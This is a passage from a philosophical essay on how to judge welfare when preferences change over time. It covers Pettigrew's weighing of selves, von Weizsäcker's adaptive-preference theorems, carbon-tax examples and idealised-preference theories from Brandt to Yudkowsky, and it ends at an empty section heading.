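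The rule does even worse when someone else applies it. Voorhoeve imagines a struggling artist who becomes a successful banker through the influence of friends and the passage of time, without coercion or deception. He is delighted with his new life. But judged by the old preferences he has given up, he is worse off, and a chance to turn him back into an artist would benefit him, although he would now regard it as a disaster.

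Pettigrew compares the rule to a tyranny of the current self, because it lets a person escape her present values only when doing so serves those values. The rule still allows some growth. His character Giang values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it a little less, so the rule can favor spending time with a friend who will make him less serious. It can't favor a change that he would not now welcome, however happy he would later be to have made it.

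### Letting the later preferences decide

The main reason to let the later self's preferences decide is that she has to live with the result. Pettigrew's brother, who loathed broccoli, joked that he didn't want to learn to like it, because then he would eat it and he hated it. The joke works because his present disgust is no reason to avoid a meal he would enjoy in two months.

The broccoli example makes the rule look better than it is, though. The brother wants enjoyable food throughout, and only the food he enjoys changes. For a preference change in the strict sense, we need someone like the young lover of risk who refuses to save for old age because he despises comfort. If he is poor at 70 and longs for comfort, most of us would think he had harmed himself, and his later preferences explain why.

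The rule can lead to a contradiction when the choice determines the later preferences. Parfit considers an evening that he could spend at a party or at home reading *King Lear*. Whichever he chose, he would never regret it. If only the preferences he ends up with count, each evening would have been better than the other. Parfit avoids the contradiction by also counting the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently, and comparing the strength of the two sets. If he would be extremely glad to have read the play and only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading the play would be the better way to spend the evening.

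In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) applies a stricter version to the man who will regret either marrying or staying single, counting only his attitude to each life while he is leading it. Suppose he would rate marriage 4 and single life 7 as a husband, but single life 2 and marriage 6 as a bachelor. We ignore the 7 and the 6, compare the 4 with the 2, and advise him to marry. He will then wish he were single, but he would have valued single life even less while living it. This method gives an answer where the two preference orderings alone give none, provided that the husband's 4 and the bachelor's 2 are on the same scale.

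Pettigrew discusses a similar approach that judges each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. It fails in the case of Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she writes, she will care only about having finished it, and once she has finished, she will no longer care. She will never have what she wants while she wants it, so the approach gives her no reason to begin. Yet it seems perfectly rational to spend years working towards something one values. We could let each of her selves value her whole life rather than the present moment, but then we would have to combine their verdicts, which is a form of weighing.

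The more serious objection is that the process being evaluated may have produced the later preferences. Voorhoeve rates the artist's possible lives on a scale from 0, the worst situation a person can conceive of by his own standards, to 1, the best. The artist gives 0.8 to his present life and 0.3 to life as a successful banker with a banker's preferences. Once he is that banker, he gives his new life 1. Judging the new life by the later preferences therefore makes the change an improvement from 0.8 to 1. By this measure, resources that help him remain an artist are worth less to him than resources that turn him into a banker, and his wish to go on caring about art has no weight.

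Pettigrew makes a similar point about Aneri, who is choosing between working as a conservation officer and training for the police. Conservation work suits her present values fairly well and would not change them. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but it would make her value conformity more, and she would then be more satisfied than she would have been in conservation. The rule requires her to join the police. It would require any change of values, however drastic, if her new values would be better satisfied than her old ones are. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one were willing to make any such exchange.

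The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), calls experiences that change a person's values "personally transformative". Pettigrew reports in a paper on nudges (gentle interventions in other people's choices) that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have worried about treating a nudge as legitimate when the nudged person approves of it afterwards. If the nudge leads to a transformative experience, she may approve only because it changed her values. Later preferences therefore fail the requirement of independence from influence in the cases where someone has the most to gain from influencing them.

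### Acting only if both agree

We could call an option better only if both the earlier and the later preferences rank it higher. This rule needs no numbers and overrules neither self. It also handles one of Parfit's hardest examples. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can satisfy at once because you will have ample supplies. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life goes on as before. If we add up satisfied desires, the drug does you a great deal of good. But you would prefer not to become an addict, and afterwards you would prefer to be cured, so your earlier and later preferences about your life as a whole both rank a life without the drug higher.

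This answer depends on counting what Parfit calls global preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of it. If the later ordering consisted of morning cravings, it would conflict with the earlier one and the rule would not settle the case.

The rule also leaves A and B unranked, which is different from a tie. If they were tied, a small pay rise would make the expedition job better than the desk job. But the expedition job with the pay rise (A+) is still unranked against B, because at 45 the man prefers B to both A and A+. Being unranked, unlike being tied, is not transitive, so the rule can satisfy every other demand in the proof.

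When the rule doesn't settle a choice, people usually leave things as they are. Suppose the man may change jobs only if both orderings favour the change. If he starts in A, he moves to A+ and stays there, but if he starts in B, he never leaves. His starting job has become a baseline, though nothing in either ordering justifies that role. Aneri, who has two offers and no current job, gets no guidance from the rule. Carroll and colleagues found a related problem with some cautious objectives for AI systems, which in many settings make inaction the only optimal behaviour.

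Judging by both earlier and later preferences resists influence better than judging by later preferences alone, but not completely. Suppose a resident prefers her town without a casino. If the casino opens and she still dislikes it, both her earlier and later orderings rank the town as worse with it. If the casino gives her a taste for gambling, the two orderings disagree, so the rule no longer counts the casino as worse. It doesn't count it as better either, because her earlier ordering still ranks the town higher without it. The practical effect depends on what the council does when the orderings disagree. A council that closes the casino only if both orderings are against it will leave it open, while a council that licenses it only if both are in favor will never let it open.

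### Weighing them

The remaining rule weights each self's valuations and adds them up. It appeals because it can count both how far a choice respects someone's present values and how well it will suit her future values. Pettigrew defends a version of it and assigns numbers to Aneri's case. Her present self gives 3 to police work and 5 to conservation work. If she joins the police, her future self will give police work 10. If she becomes a conservation officer, her values will stay the same, so her future self will still give that job 5. Let α be the weight of her present self and 1 − α the weight of her future self, whichever job she takes.

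- Police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α), which equals 10 − 7α.
- Conservation work scores 5α + 5(1 − α), which equals 5.

Police work scores higher if α, the weight Aneri gives her present self, is below 5/7. With equal weights, it scores 6.5 and conservation scores 5. If α is above 5/7, she should choose conservation. Weighing both selves' preferences seems a better way to think about her decision than using only one self's, since she can accept that her future satisfaction matters without being willing to become just anyone to get it.

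Weighing avoids the contradiction in the proof because it uses more than the ranking of each pair. The points in the table are a crude example, known as the Borda count. If A and B are the only jobs, they tie with 3 points each. If A+ is also available, B gets 4 points and A gets 3. Suppose the third job is instead A−, a worse-paid version of the expedition job that the man ranks just below A at both ages. Then A gets 5 points and B gets 4. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore affect which of two jobs scores higher.

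Pettigrew thinks that giving up pairwise independence is reasonable, because the number of options between A and B is rough evidence of how strongly someone prefers one to the other. The usual worry about the Borda count is that voters will misreport their rankings. This mostly doesn't apply to selves, since they don't cast votes, but Pettigrew notes that a woman could train herself to dislike a rival career, which would move it down her ranking and make her favourite more likely to win. She wouldn't have to lie, because her preferences really would have changed. He doubts that this is often possible and doesn't count it as a strong objection to the method, but it is a weakness in a standard that has to resist influence.

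Numerical weights don't remove that weakness. Suppose the police academy trained its recruits so intensively that Aneri's future self would give police work 20. Police work would then score 20 − 17α and win unless her present self had more than 15/17 of the weight. If the scale has no upper limit, a strong enough influence can overcome any weight below 1 for her present self, and a weight of 1 makes her present self a dictator again.

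Voorhoeve objects that compromises between the earlier and later selves keep the drawbacks of both extremes. He considers weighting preferences by how long a person has them. If someone had an artist's preferences for 30 years and then a banker's for 10, this weighting would count evening classes that revived his taste for art as improving his welfare, even while he saw no value in them. Parfit has a comparable case in which he spends 50 years working and paying to save Venice, and then stops caring about it. A theory that counts both the strength and duration of preferences could require him to keep paying if he has few years left to live, even though he will never want to again.

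Pettigrew's approach doesn't tie the weights to duration. In Aneri's example, he gives her past selves no weight, but only as an assumption for the calculation. If we choose the weights freely, we can avoid the result about Venice. But unequal weights violate both symmetry between selves and pairwise independence, and they need a justification that the preferences don't supply.

### Putting two selves on one scale

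Pettigrew uses a voting example to show what numbers add to rankings. In one group of three people, the members give option *a* 10, 4 and 7, and option *b* 1, 5 and 3. In another, they give *a* 5, 1 and 6, and *b* 4, 10 and 4. In both groups the first and third members prefer *a* and the second prefers *b*, so a rule that used only the rankings would have to treat the groups alike. But the averages favour *a* by 7 to 3 in the first group and *b* by 6 to 4 in the second.

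We can get numbers for one self fairly easily. We score her worst outcome 0 and her best outcome 1, then find the gamble between them that she considers exactly as good as some third outcome. If that gamble is a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome scores 0.7. Her willingness to take risks is evidence of how strongly she wants things. But her 0 and 1 are still arbitrary. If we halved the future police officer's score of 10, police work would score 4 under equal weights, and Aneri would choose conservation.

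The simplest proposal is to assume that everyone's worst outcome, scored 0, is equally bad and everyone's best, scored 1, is equally good. Pettigrew objects that a man with a dark imagination could then make his life better by thinking up new horrors. Each new horror would be scored 0 and would raise the score of everything above it, including a lemon ice cream. A process could therefore raise people's scores by frightening them. Voorhoeve's figures for the artist use this convention for each set of preferences separately. The banker's score of 1 means that he can conceive of nothing better, but it doesn't establish that he values his life more than the artist valued his at 0.8.

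The economist John Harsanyi proposed asking one person to compare being Ben in one situation with being Camille in another. Aneri could try this with her own selves at different times. But someone considering parenthood would have to compare losing her job as the person she is now with being a parent whose child has lost a job. According to Pettigrew, a central claim of Paul's book is that we can't judge such things accurately before we have lived through the change.

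Another idea is to anchor the scale to preferences that haven't changed. Aneri prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and joining the police presumably won't alter that. But Pettigrew points out that only the amount by which chocolate improves an otherwise fixed life stays the same. Aneri's changed self assigns a higher or lower value to each of the lives themselves, as a police officer or a conservation officer. So the ice cream gives the two selves a common unit but no common zero. The zero matters because her two careers would produce different future selves. If we lowered every value on the police officer's scale by 4, police work would score 4.5 with equal weights, which is below conservation's score.

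In Pettigrew's own solution, Aneri compares differences across time. Suppose that before joining the police she scored a life as an officer with chocolate ice cream at 4 and the same life with vanilla at 3. Afterwards she judges that the chocolate version has risen in her estimation by as much as the old gap between the two, so it now scores 5 on her old scale. Together with a second judgment of this kind, about an outcome she values differently, this fixes the unit and the zero of her new scale. Pettigrew thinks people can reasonably be expected to make such comparisons, which don't require them to say how intense a desire is in absolute terms.

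For modest changes he is probably right. People do say they care about something twice as much as they used to, and this seems meaningful. But only someone with access to both sets of values can make the comparison. Before the change, Aneri has to predict how she will feel, and if Paul is right, she can't do so reliably in the cases that matter most. After the change, she must rely on memory, and an experience that altered her values may also have altered how she remembers the old ones. A convert may honestly recall that his former life never meant much to him. If his earlier self would have denied this, we have to decide which of them to believe before we can weigh their preferences.

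Because of such difficulties, Voorhoeve looks beyond preference satisfaction. He suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with very different values can recognise, such as health, leisure, wealth, time with family and friends, and success in one's main endeavours. The list would also include the conditions people need to keep or develop the tastes they want to have. The same weights would apply to the artist and the banker, so nobody would have to choose between his two orderings or put them on one scale. Critics object that using a common list can't fully respect each person's view of her own good, and Voorhoeve replies that using a preference standard can't do so either once preferences change. Someone could still raise the artist's score by steering him towards a career in which success came more easily, because the list counts success in a person's main endeavours.

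## Welfare economics when tastes adapt

Most economists would rather keep judging policies by people's own preferences than adopt a common list of goods like Voorhoeve's. *The Scope and Limits of Preference Sovereignty* (Cowen 1993) describes the norm they follow, which is to treat tastes as information about personal welfare and judge a policy by how well it satisfies them. Under this norm, the best outcome for a given starting distribution of wealth is the one that uses up every gain from trade. But economists define those gains relative to fixed ordinal preferences, and the Pareto criterion and cost-benefit analysis rely on that definition.

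The Pareto criterion gives no definite result until we choose an ordering for each person, as with the housing policy that changed where residents wanted to live. Cost-benefit analysis can give opposite results before and after tastes change, so it can support whichever decision has already been made. Suppose a tram line would cost a city $100 million, and residents who are used to driving would together pay $80 million to have it. On this analysis, the city should not build it. If the city builds it anyway and people come to like travelling by tram, they may value it at $130 million, and the same analysis would then imply that building it was right.

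In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares measuring welfare by adaptive tastes to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks this difficulty explains why economists have assumed fixed tastes for so long. George Stigler and Gary Becker even proposed in 1977 that everyone has the same, unchanging tastes. Von Weizsäcker answers that a changing rod can still be useful if we know how it changes.

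### Two people who switch

Von Weizsäcker's first attempt, *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971), covered only two goods. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he recalls that many theorists doubted the result would extend to more goods and that nobody followed it up. That paper extends it to any number of goods, and his *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024) develops the theory at book length.

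On the 2013 definition, a person's tastes are adaptive if any option she prefers to the one she is used to is still preferred to it once she has got used to the new one. For example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed tastes satisfy the definition trivially. So does the self-confirming pattern, in which a person prefers whichever of two lives she is leading. (Jon Elster uses the same term for sour grapes, where people come to disparage what they can't have.)

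Von Weizsäcker then asks whether a sequence of changes can lead back to where it began if each step is an improvement by the tastes the person has when she takes it.

Suppose a commuter drives to work and has $10 a day left to spend. She is attached to whichever way of travelling she is used to, and the attachment is worth $2.50 a day to her. If payments come in whole dollars, she will switch to the train for an extra $3 a day but not for $2. After a year she is attached to the train and will go back to driving only for another $3 a day, which leaves her driving with $16 a day. She never gets back to driving with $10, however often she switches.

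A novelty-seeker starts in the same position but tires of whatever he is used to. A change is worth $1.50 a day to him, so he will give up $1 a day to get one.

| | Attached commuter | Novelty-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Car, $10 | Car, $10 |
| After one switch | Train, $13 | Train, $9 |
| After two switches | Car, $16 | Car, $8 |
| After three switches | Train, $19 | Train, $7 |

Each switch improves the novelty-seeker's situation by his tastes at the time, yet after ten switches he is driving again with nothing left to spend. If someone then gives him $10 a day, which he also counts as an improvement, he is back where he started. Von Weizsäcker calls such tastes anti-adaptive. Bykvist's man, who will regret his choice whether he marries or stays single, has them too.

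The novelty-seeker may not have been foolish. A man who wants fish after several days of meat just likes variety, and von Weizsäcker deals with him by taking a longer period as the unit of consumption. If the novelty-seeker, comparing whole years, would rather have a year of changes and less money, he has paid for something he wants. If he would rather have spent the year driving with $10 a day, his improvements have left him worse off by his own ranking of years. We can't tell which is true by looking at one switch at a time.

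### What the theorem says

The commuter's case suggests that the choices of people with adaptive tastes never cycle, but the definition alone doesn't guarantee this. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with three baskets of goods, A, B and C.

| Basket she is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

A person who is used to A prefers B to A, and she still prefers B once she is used to it. The same holds for the moves from B to C and from C to A, so her tastes are adaptive. But these three improvements take her from A to B to C and back to A.

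We could exclude such circles by assuming that all her utilities are on one scale and that each basket scores highest when she is used to it. Each voluntary change would then raise her score, and getting used to the new basket would never lower it, so she couldn't return to a basket with a lower score. This argument needs the common scale that is so hard to establish between earlier and later selves. Von Weizsäcker uses it only to aid intuition. His first theorem uses orderings alone, and adds these conditions to adaptiveness:

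- Continuity: sufficiently small changes in the baskets or in her tastes don't reverse a strict preference.
- Non-satiation: she prefers more of every good.
- Regularity: if two different tastes give different indifference curves through the same basket, the curves meet only at that basket.
- With more than two goods, a further condition on detours. Roughly, if she can improve from x to y and then from y to z, some mixture of x and z could take the place of y.

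Under these conditions, a sequence of improvements never leads back to its starting point. The proof covers a simplified model in which tastes adjust fully after one period. When tastes adjust gradually, von Weizsäcker must also assume that a person never values a basket less as she gets used to it.

The second theorem assumes that sequences of improvements never circle. It also assumes continuity, non-satiation and a stable long-run demand, meaning that at constant prices and income a person's purchases settle on one basket whatever her initial tastes. Under these assumptions, a function V ranks all baskets independently of what she is used to. V(y) is greater than V(x) if and only if some sequence of improvements leads from x to y. Her long-run purchases are also those she would make if she were maximising V. The proof uses the fact that whenever she settles on one basket though she could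 have afforded another, a sequence of improvements leads from the second to the first. Since improvements never circle, her long-run choices can't circle either, and economists already knew that such choices fit a single ranking.

The 2005 paper defines "adaptive" as the absence of circles, so only the second part needs proof. The summary of von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, states that improvement sequences never circle "if and only if" preferences are adaptive. With the pairwise definition, this holds only under the further conditions, as the three baskets show.

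Von Weizsäcker illustrates the theory with two goods, and a similar but simpler example shows how V works. Suppose someone is used to *a* car trips and *b* train trips a month. She judges any combination of *c* car trips and *t* train trips by the sum a/c + b/t and prefers lower sums. The combination she is used to always scores 2. She begins with 12 car trips and 4 train trips. If a planner offers her 6 car trips and 15 train trips, the sum is 12/6 + 4/15, or about 2.27, so she refuses. But she would accept 9 car trips and 7 train trips, which score 12/9 + 4/7, or about 1.90. Once she is used to those, 6 and 15 score 9/6 + 7/15, or about 1.97, so she accepts them too.

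Here V is the number of car trips multiplied by the number of train trips. It rises from 48 to 63 and then to 90. V rises with every change she accepts, because if a/c and b/t add up to less than 2, their product is less than 1, so c × t is greater than a × b. She can therefore never return to 12 and 4 by improvements alone.

### From a path to a verdict

V shows which baskets a person could reach through changes she would accept at the time, but not how satisfied she would be with them. To draw conclusions about welfare, von Weizsäcker adds the Improvement Axiom, under which people prefer a sequence of improvements to staying at its starting point, even though they know that their tastes will change. The 2013 version applies only if they also expect that improvements won't lead them back to where they began, so the axiom doesn't support the novelty-seeker's switches.

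If we accept the axiom, we can call a move from x to y progress when V(y) is greater than V(x). Von Weizsäcker argues that cost-benefit analysis then remains meaningful if analysts apply it to long-run demand, the purchases people settle into after their tastes have adjusted. He also extends the idea to many people by looking for paths on which everybody improves. He admits that accepting such a path requires people not to mind when their neighbours gain much more than they do.

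One clear advantage of the ranking over rules that favour earlier or later preferences is that nobody can change it just by getting someone used to something first, because V doesn't depend on what she is used to. The ranking can still change if someone alters how her tastes respond to what she consumes. A casino that redesigns its machines to be more habit-forming might do this, and V would then reflect the customer's altered response.

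Addiction also makes the axiom doubtful. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, agrees that people would often welcome a path of improvements, such as learning to enjoy the piano. But alcohol and tobacco also make people want more of what they have already consumed, and someone who foresaw where the path led might well refuse to start. A smoker may prefer each step to the one before and still wish she had never started.

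Vanberg also objects to inferring a ranking of outcomes from the gradual changes a person would accept. Under the axiom, the traveller would accept two such changes. It doesn't follow that 6 car trips and 15 train trips are better for her than 12 and 4, and at the beginning she didn't think they were. A government that treated V as her true ranking could force the whole change on her at once, much as a parent forces a child to practise the piano. Vanberg thinks this conflicts with von Weizsäcker's own commitment to individual freedom. If what matters is that people choose for themselves, we don't need a single ranking of the outcomes, and it makes no difference whether preferences are adaptive.

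This seems right about coercion, but a planner who respects free choice still has to decide which choices to offer. Von Weizsäcker's theory gives her a reason to proceed in steps that people welcome. He goes further when he praises entrepreneurs for launching products that most people would have rejected beforehand but approve of afterwards. Nobody has to buy such a product, but if the approval comes from the changed tastes, citing it as proof of improvement amounts to judging the product by the later preferences.

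### When the starting point decides

Von Weizsäcker's theorem doesn't cover the attached commuter, even though her choices never form a cycle. She can drive and have $10 a day, or take the train and have $12. If she is used to driving, the extra $2 isn't enough to make her switch, and if she is used to the train, she has even less reason to switch. No sequence of improvements leads from either position to the other.

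The same is true of driving with $10 and taking the train with $10. If V existed, driving with $10 would have to score the same as taking the train with $10 and taking it with $12. But she prefers the train with $12 to the train with $10, so their scores must differ. This contradiction has the same form as the one about the three jobs, where a small pay rise improved one job without making it better than the alternative.

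Two of the theorem's conditions fail here. She can't gradually replace her car journeys with train journeys, because the example offers only whole ways of life. What she settles on also depends on where she starts. In 2005 von Weizsäcker noted that his proof doesn't simply carry over to goods that come in whole units. In 2013 he added that if the long-run outcome depends on a consumer's initial tastes, she will very likely end up with a basket that is the best among similar ones but may not be the best overall.

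Her attachment to the way she already commutes keeps her from paying for a series of swaps that returns her to where she started, but it doesn't show whether driving or taking the train is better for her. Offered a free choice between driving with $10 and the train with $12, she will keep whichever she is used to. An employer could therefore determine which one she keeps by giving new staff a rail pass for their first year. A neutral verdict would require a reason to treat one starting point as the right one, which her attachment does not provide.

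### Choosing an outlook in advance

A rival approach treats some changes of taste as decisions. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues describe people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. These people evaluate a future outcome by giving some weight to their current worldview and some to the one they expect to have. Bernheim and colleagues call the trait that determines these weights "mindset flexibility".

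Suppose a driver now rates driving 6 and cycling 4, but would rate cycling 9 if she adopted a cyclist's outlook. If she gives that outlook a weight of λ, cycling with it scores 4(1 − λ) + 9λ, or 4 + 5λ, so she will adopt the outlook and cycle if λ is greater than 0.4. This sum has the same form as Pettigrew's for Aneri, but Pettigrew asks how a person should weigh her selves, while Bernheim and colleagues are explaining how people come to have their preferences.

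Unlike von Weizsäcker's consumer, who can adapt without foreseeing where she will end up, this driver looks ahead and partly chooses her future tastes. This gives us a basis for comparing driving and cycling even when each is self-confirming. But she has to compare 4 with 9 across two outlooks, which again raises the problem of a common scale. Her answer also depends on λ, so if her flexibility came from a campaign to make drivers more open to change, the campaign would have helped to produce the approval that seemed to justify it.

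### Trams, diets and carbon taxes

Climate policy lasts long enough to change tastes on a large scale. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, begin with someone planning a new urban district. They cite transport research showing that people who move from a city with good public transport to one built around cars tend to own fewer cars, apparently because they keep their old habits. The studies don't settle whether people learn these habits from the streets themselves or from their neighbours, but either way they need suitable infrastructure to learn them.

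Diets may change in a similar way, since food preferences are largely cultural and teaching children about nutrition can influence them. Status symbols change too. Mattauch and Hepburn note that leisure was a mark of wealth in the economist Thorstein Veblen's time, whereas people today may work long hours to afford things that impress others. They also cite a survey of nine experiments in which incentives seem to have changed people's later preferences. Paying people to protect the climate could therefore weaken their wish to protect it for its own sake.

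These changes affect what a policy appears to cost. Suppose the residents of a town emit E thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by driving, and the driving that emits the last tonne is worth 200 − 2E dollars to them. Without a tax, they emit 100 thousand tonnes. A tax of $120 a tonne cuts emissions to 40 thousand tonnes, and the driving they give up is worth $3.6 million to them (60 thousand tonnes at an average of $60).

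Now suppose a new tram network changes their tastes, so the last tonne is worth only 140 − 2E dollars to them. Without a tax, they would emit 70 thousand tonnes. A tax of $60 is enough to meet the same target, and the driving they give up is worth $0.9 million. Judged by their old tastes, though, they are still going without driving worth $3.6 million.

Mattauch and Hepburn conclude that policies which change preferences can change the optimal carbon tax. In this example, whether they do depends on the goal. If each tonne always did $120 of damage and the town had no fixed target, the best tax would stay at $120 and emissions would fall to 10 thousand tonnes.

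The planner can't avoid influencing residents by doing nothing, because an unregulated district also shapes their habits. The climate target doesn't determine which district to build either. Mattauch and Hepburn compare a transport system of electric cars with one based on walking, cycling and public transport, both using renewable energy. The two differ in privacy, comfort, health and social cohesion, and residents could well come to prefer whichever system they grew up with.

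Von Weizsäcker's approach would help if the city could move from cars to trams through a series of changes that residents welcomed, such as more frequent buses and then a first tram line. But half a tram line may be of little use, so the intermediate steps may not be improvements. His theory also starts from a person's existing habits, which children born in the new district don't have.

When an intervention is small, we can often decide between conflicting preferences by looking at what else the person wants. If a man takes cake when the cafeteria puts it in front of the fruit, but regrets it whenever he trains for a marathon, his other aims favour fruit. But redesigning a city may change people's other aims too. People who stop driving may come to care more about their neighbourhood and less about privacy, and their new aims will then support their new way of travelling.

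A more cautious method is to estimate the cost to drivers using both their old and new tastes, which gives a range. In the example, a policy with climate benefits of $5 million would be worth its cost to the town's drivers by either estimate. With benefits of $2 million, it would pass only by their new tastes, and the planner would need other evidence, such as the effects on health and travel times. This fits the view of the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson that preferences are evidence of what is good for people, but that welfare does not consist in satisfying them.

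Mattauch and Hepburn likewise think that substantive measures of welfare may guide climate policy better than preference satisfaction does, though they don't find these measures entirely satisfactory. They also suggest that economists might keep the standard approach by using people's more fundamental preferences. A resident who switches from car to tram may have wanted the same thing throughout, to get to work quickly and safely. But someone who loves driving for its own sake has lost something a faster tram doesn't replace, and the planner would have to decide whether that love was fundamental.

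## Idealised preferences and their starting point

Looking for a resident's more fundamental preferences is a mild form of idealisation, which corrects people's preferences before counting them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, illustrates the appeal with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible, so the marriage would do her no good. Idealisation might also settle conflicts between earlier and later preferences, since the two selves might agree if both knew the facts and reasoned well. But someone has to decide whose preferences to correct, and that choice can matter as much as the corrections.

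### A person, a correction and a result

Every version of idealisation starts with a person, applies a correction to her, and counts what she would then want as her good. We can write f(p, c) for what person p would want after correction c. A standard based on f is independent of influence if the process under evaluation can't change f(p, c), even if it changes p.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed exposing a person's desires, repeatedly and vividly, to the relevant facts available in her day. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. On his account, her good is what she would still want, or come to want, after it.

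One difficulty is that full information can turn someone into a person with quite different needs. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed counterpart has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The counterpart's wish for a hard problem has little to do with what would be good for the labourer. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this difficulty by treating the informed counterpart as an adviser. On this view, the labourer's good is what the counterpart would want the labourer to want, given the labourer's actual situation. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls such a figure an "Ideal Advisor".

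Harsanyi corrects people's preferences to those they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. Fumagalli (2025) points out in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that Harsanyi also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy. This exclusion breaks with content neutrality. The political philosopher Richard Arneson kept the correction without the exclusion, but counted only what people would prefer on their own behalf.

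The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and would act where those wishes agreed.

| Version | Starting person | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | The person with her present desires | Repeated, vivid exposure to available facts | What she would then desire |
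| Railton | The person in her present situation | Full and vivid information, no errors of thought | What she would then want her actual self to want |
| Harsanyi | The person with her present preferences | Relevant facts, careful reasoning, a suitable state of mind | What she would then prefer, minus antisocial preferences |
| Arneson | The person with her present preferences | Long, calm deliberation with full information and no mistakes | What she would then prefer on her own behalf |
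| Yudkowsky | Humanity | More knowledge, faster thought, becoming more the people we wish to be, growing up further together | Wishes on which the extrapolated people agree |

All five start with people as they are, regardless of what made them that way. Yudkowsky's correction is unusual because it uses meta-preferences as well as facts and reasoning. Meta-preferences might also be used to test whether an influence was legitimate, but an influence can change them too.

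### What the starting person brings with her

Correcting preferences works well when they rest on mistakes. If the woman whose neighbour opened a music club undervalued her quiet evenings because she thought the club would soon close, learning the facts would correct this. But the club changed her tastes, and neither her old rate of two meals for a quiet evening nor her new rate of half a meal depends on a false belief. She could hold either rate while knowing exactly what the evenings and meals are like. The debt may therefore still be 8 meals under her corrected earlier preferences and 2 under her corrected later ones.

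Brandt expected facts to do more than this, with vivid exposure to them weakening some desires that people had absorbed from their culture without much experience of the thing desired. That seems plausible for someone who smokes because films made it look glamorous, but less plausible for the woman, who enjoys her meals out every week and has plenty of experience to support her new taste.

A more drastic correction might produce preferences that have little to do with the person. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, supposes that if she had all publicly available information, she would lose any desire to read and learn. We could not infer from this whether reading is in her interest now. Thoma suggests that hypothetical preferences have authority only if a person would reach them by good reasoning from her current interests and that reasoning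 would leave her fundamental interests unchanged.

This condition keeps her idealised preferences recognisably hers, but it also allows influence to affect them. If the neighbour has changed one of her fundamental interests, good reasoning that preserves those interests will preserve the change. Theorists who want idealised preferences to have authority for the actual person have a reason to keep them close to her, but the closer they are, the more they depend on whatever shaped her.

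Influence on a person affects Railton's adviser both through the adviser's own concerns, which develop from that person's, and through the person's situation, which the adviser has to take into account. Suppose a casino has given a resident a strong taste for gambling. Even an adviser who had lost that taste might want him to go on gambling in moderation, because quitting would now make him miserable.

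### The same facts in two orders

Suppose Ines is choosing between joining a lifeboat crew and working in the harbour office, and is currently drawn to both equally. To correct her preferences, she takes in two sets of facts as vividly as possible. One is about what rescues are like for the crew and the people they save. The other is about what happens to injured crew members and to the families of those who drown.

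Her score measures how much more she cares about rescuing people than about staying safe, and it starts at 0. While it is strictly between −2 and 2, the facts about rescues raise it by 2 and the facts about losses lower it by 2. At 2 or −2 she is committed, and neither set of facts changes her score.

| Stage | Rescues first | Losses first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After the first set of facts | 2 | −2 |
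| After the second set | 2 | −2 |
| After going through both sets again | 2 | −2 |
| What she wants | Lifeboat | Harbour office |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a familiar psychological pattern. Once Ines feels that she belongs with the crew, she sees the drownings as evidence of how badly it needs people. If she has already taken in the grief of the families, she may admire the rescues but think somebody else should do them. In both columns she ends up knowing the same facts and makes no error in reasoning. Both preferences are stable, because going through the facts again doesn't change them. So either preference would pass Brandt's test.

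Beliefs need not depend on order in this way. Suppose Ines starts with even odds that the boat is seaworthy. A surveyor's report multiplies the odds by 4 and a mechanic's report halves them. She ends up with odds of 2 to 1 whichever she reads first, because 1 × 4 × ½ equals 1 × ½ × 4. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, describe this independence from order as a core tenet of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in response to evidence. They add that order effects may emerge if one piece of information changes someone's motivation to process another. Their experiment concerns beliefs about ballot propositions, so it isn't direct evidence about ideals. But the rule for beliefs gives us no reason to expect what people want to be independent of order, and in Ines's case the first set of facts changes how she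 responds to the second.

How often this happens is an empirical question. In experiments, even professional philosophers have judged moral dilemmas differently depending on which dilemma they read first. Critics doubt that such effects last, and if they wear off, repeated exposure should remove them. But repeated exposure can't remove a difference like the one between the two versions of Ines, because her commitments have changed.

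We could average the results of both orders, which gives Ines a score of 0 and a tie. If the harbour office then offered slightly better pay, it would win, even though she would firmly reject it if she saw the rescues first. We could instead count only the preferences that every order produces, but that would leave her two careers unranked.

How a fact is framed can matter, as well as where it comes in the order. Two films of the same rescue, one shot from the deck and the other from the pier, might leave Ines with different feelings about it. Loeb (1995) uses this point as part of his case against Brandt. He thinks Railton handles it better, but only by using an idealisation that undermines Railton's requirement that a person's good be able to engage her.

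### Who chooses the procedure

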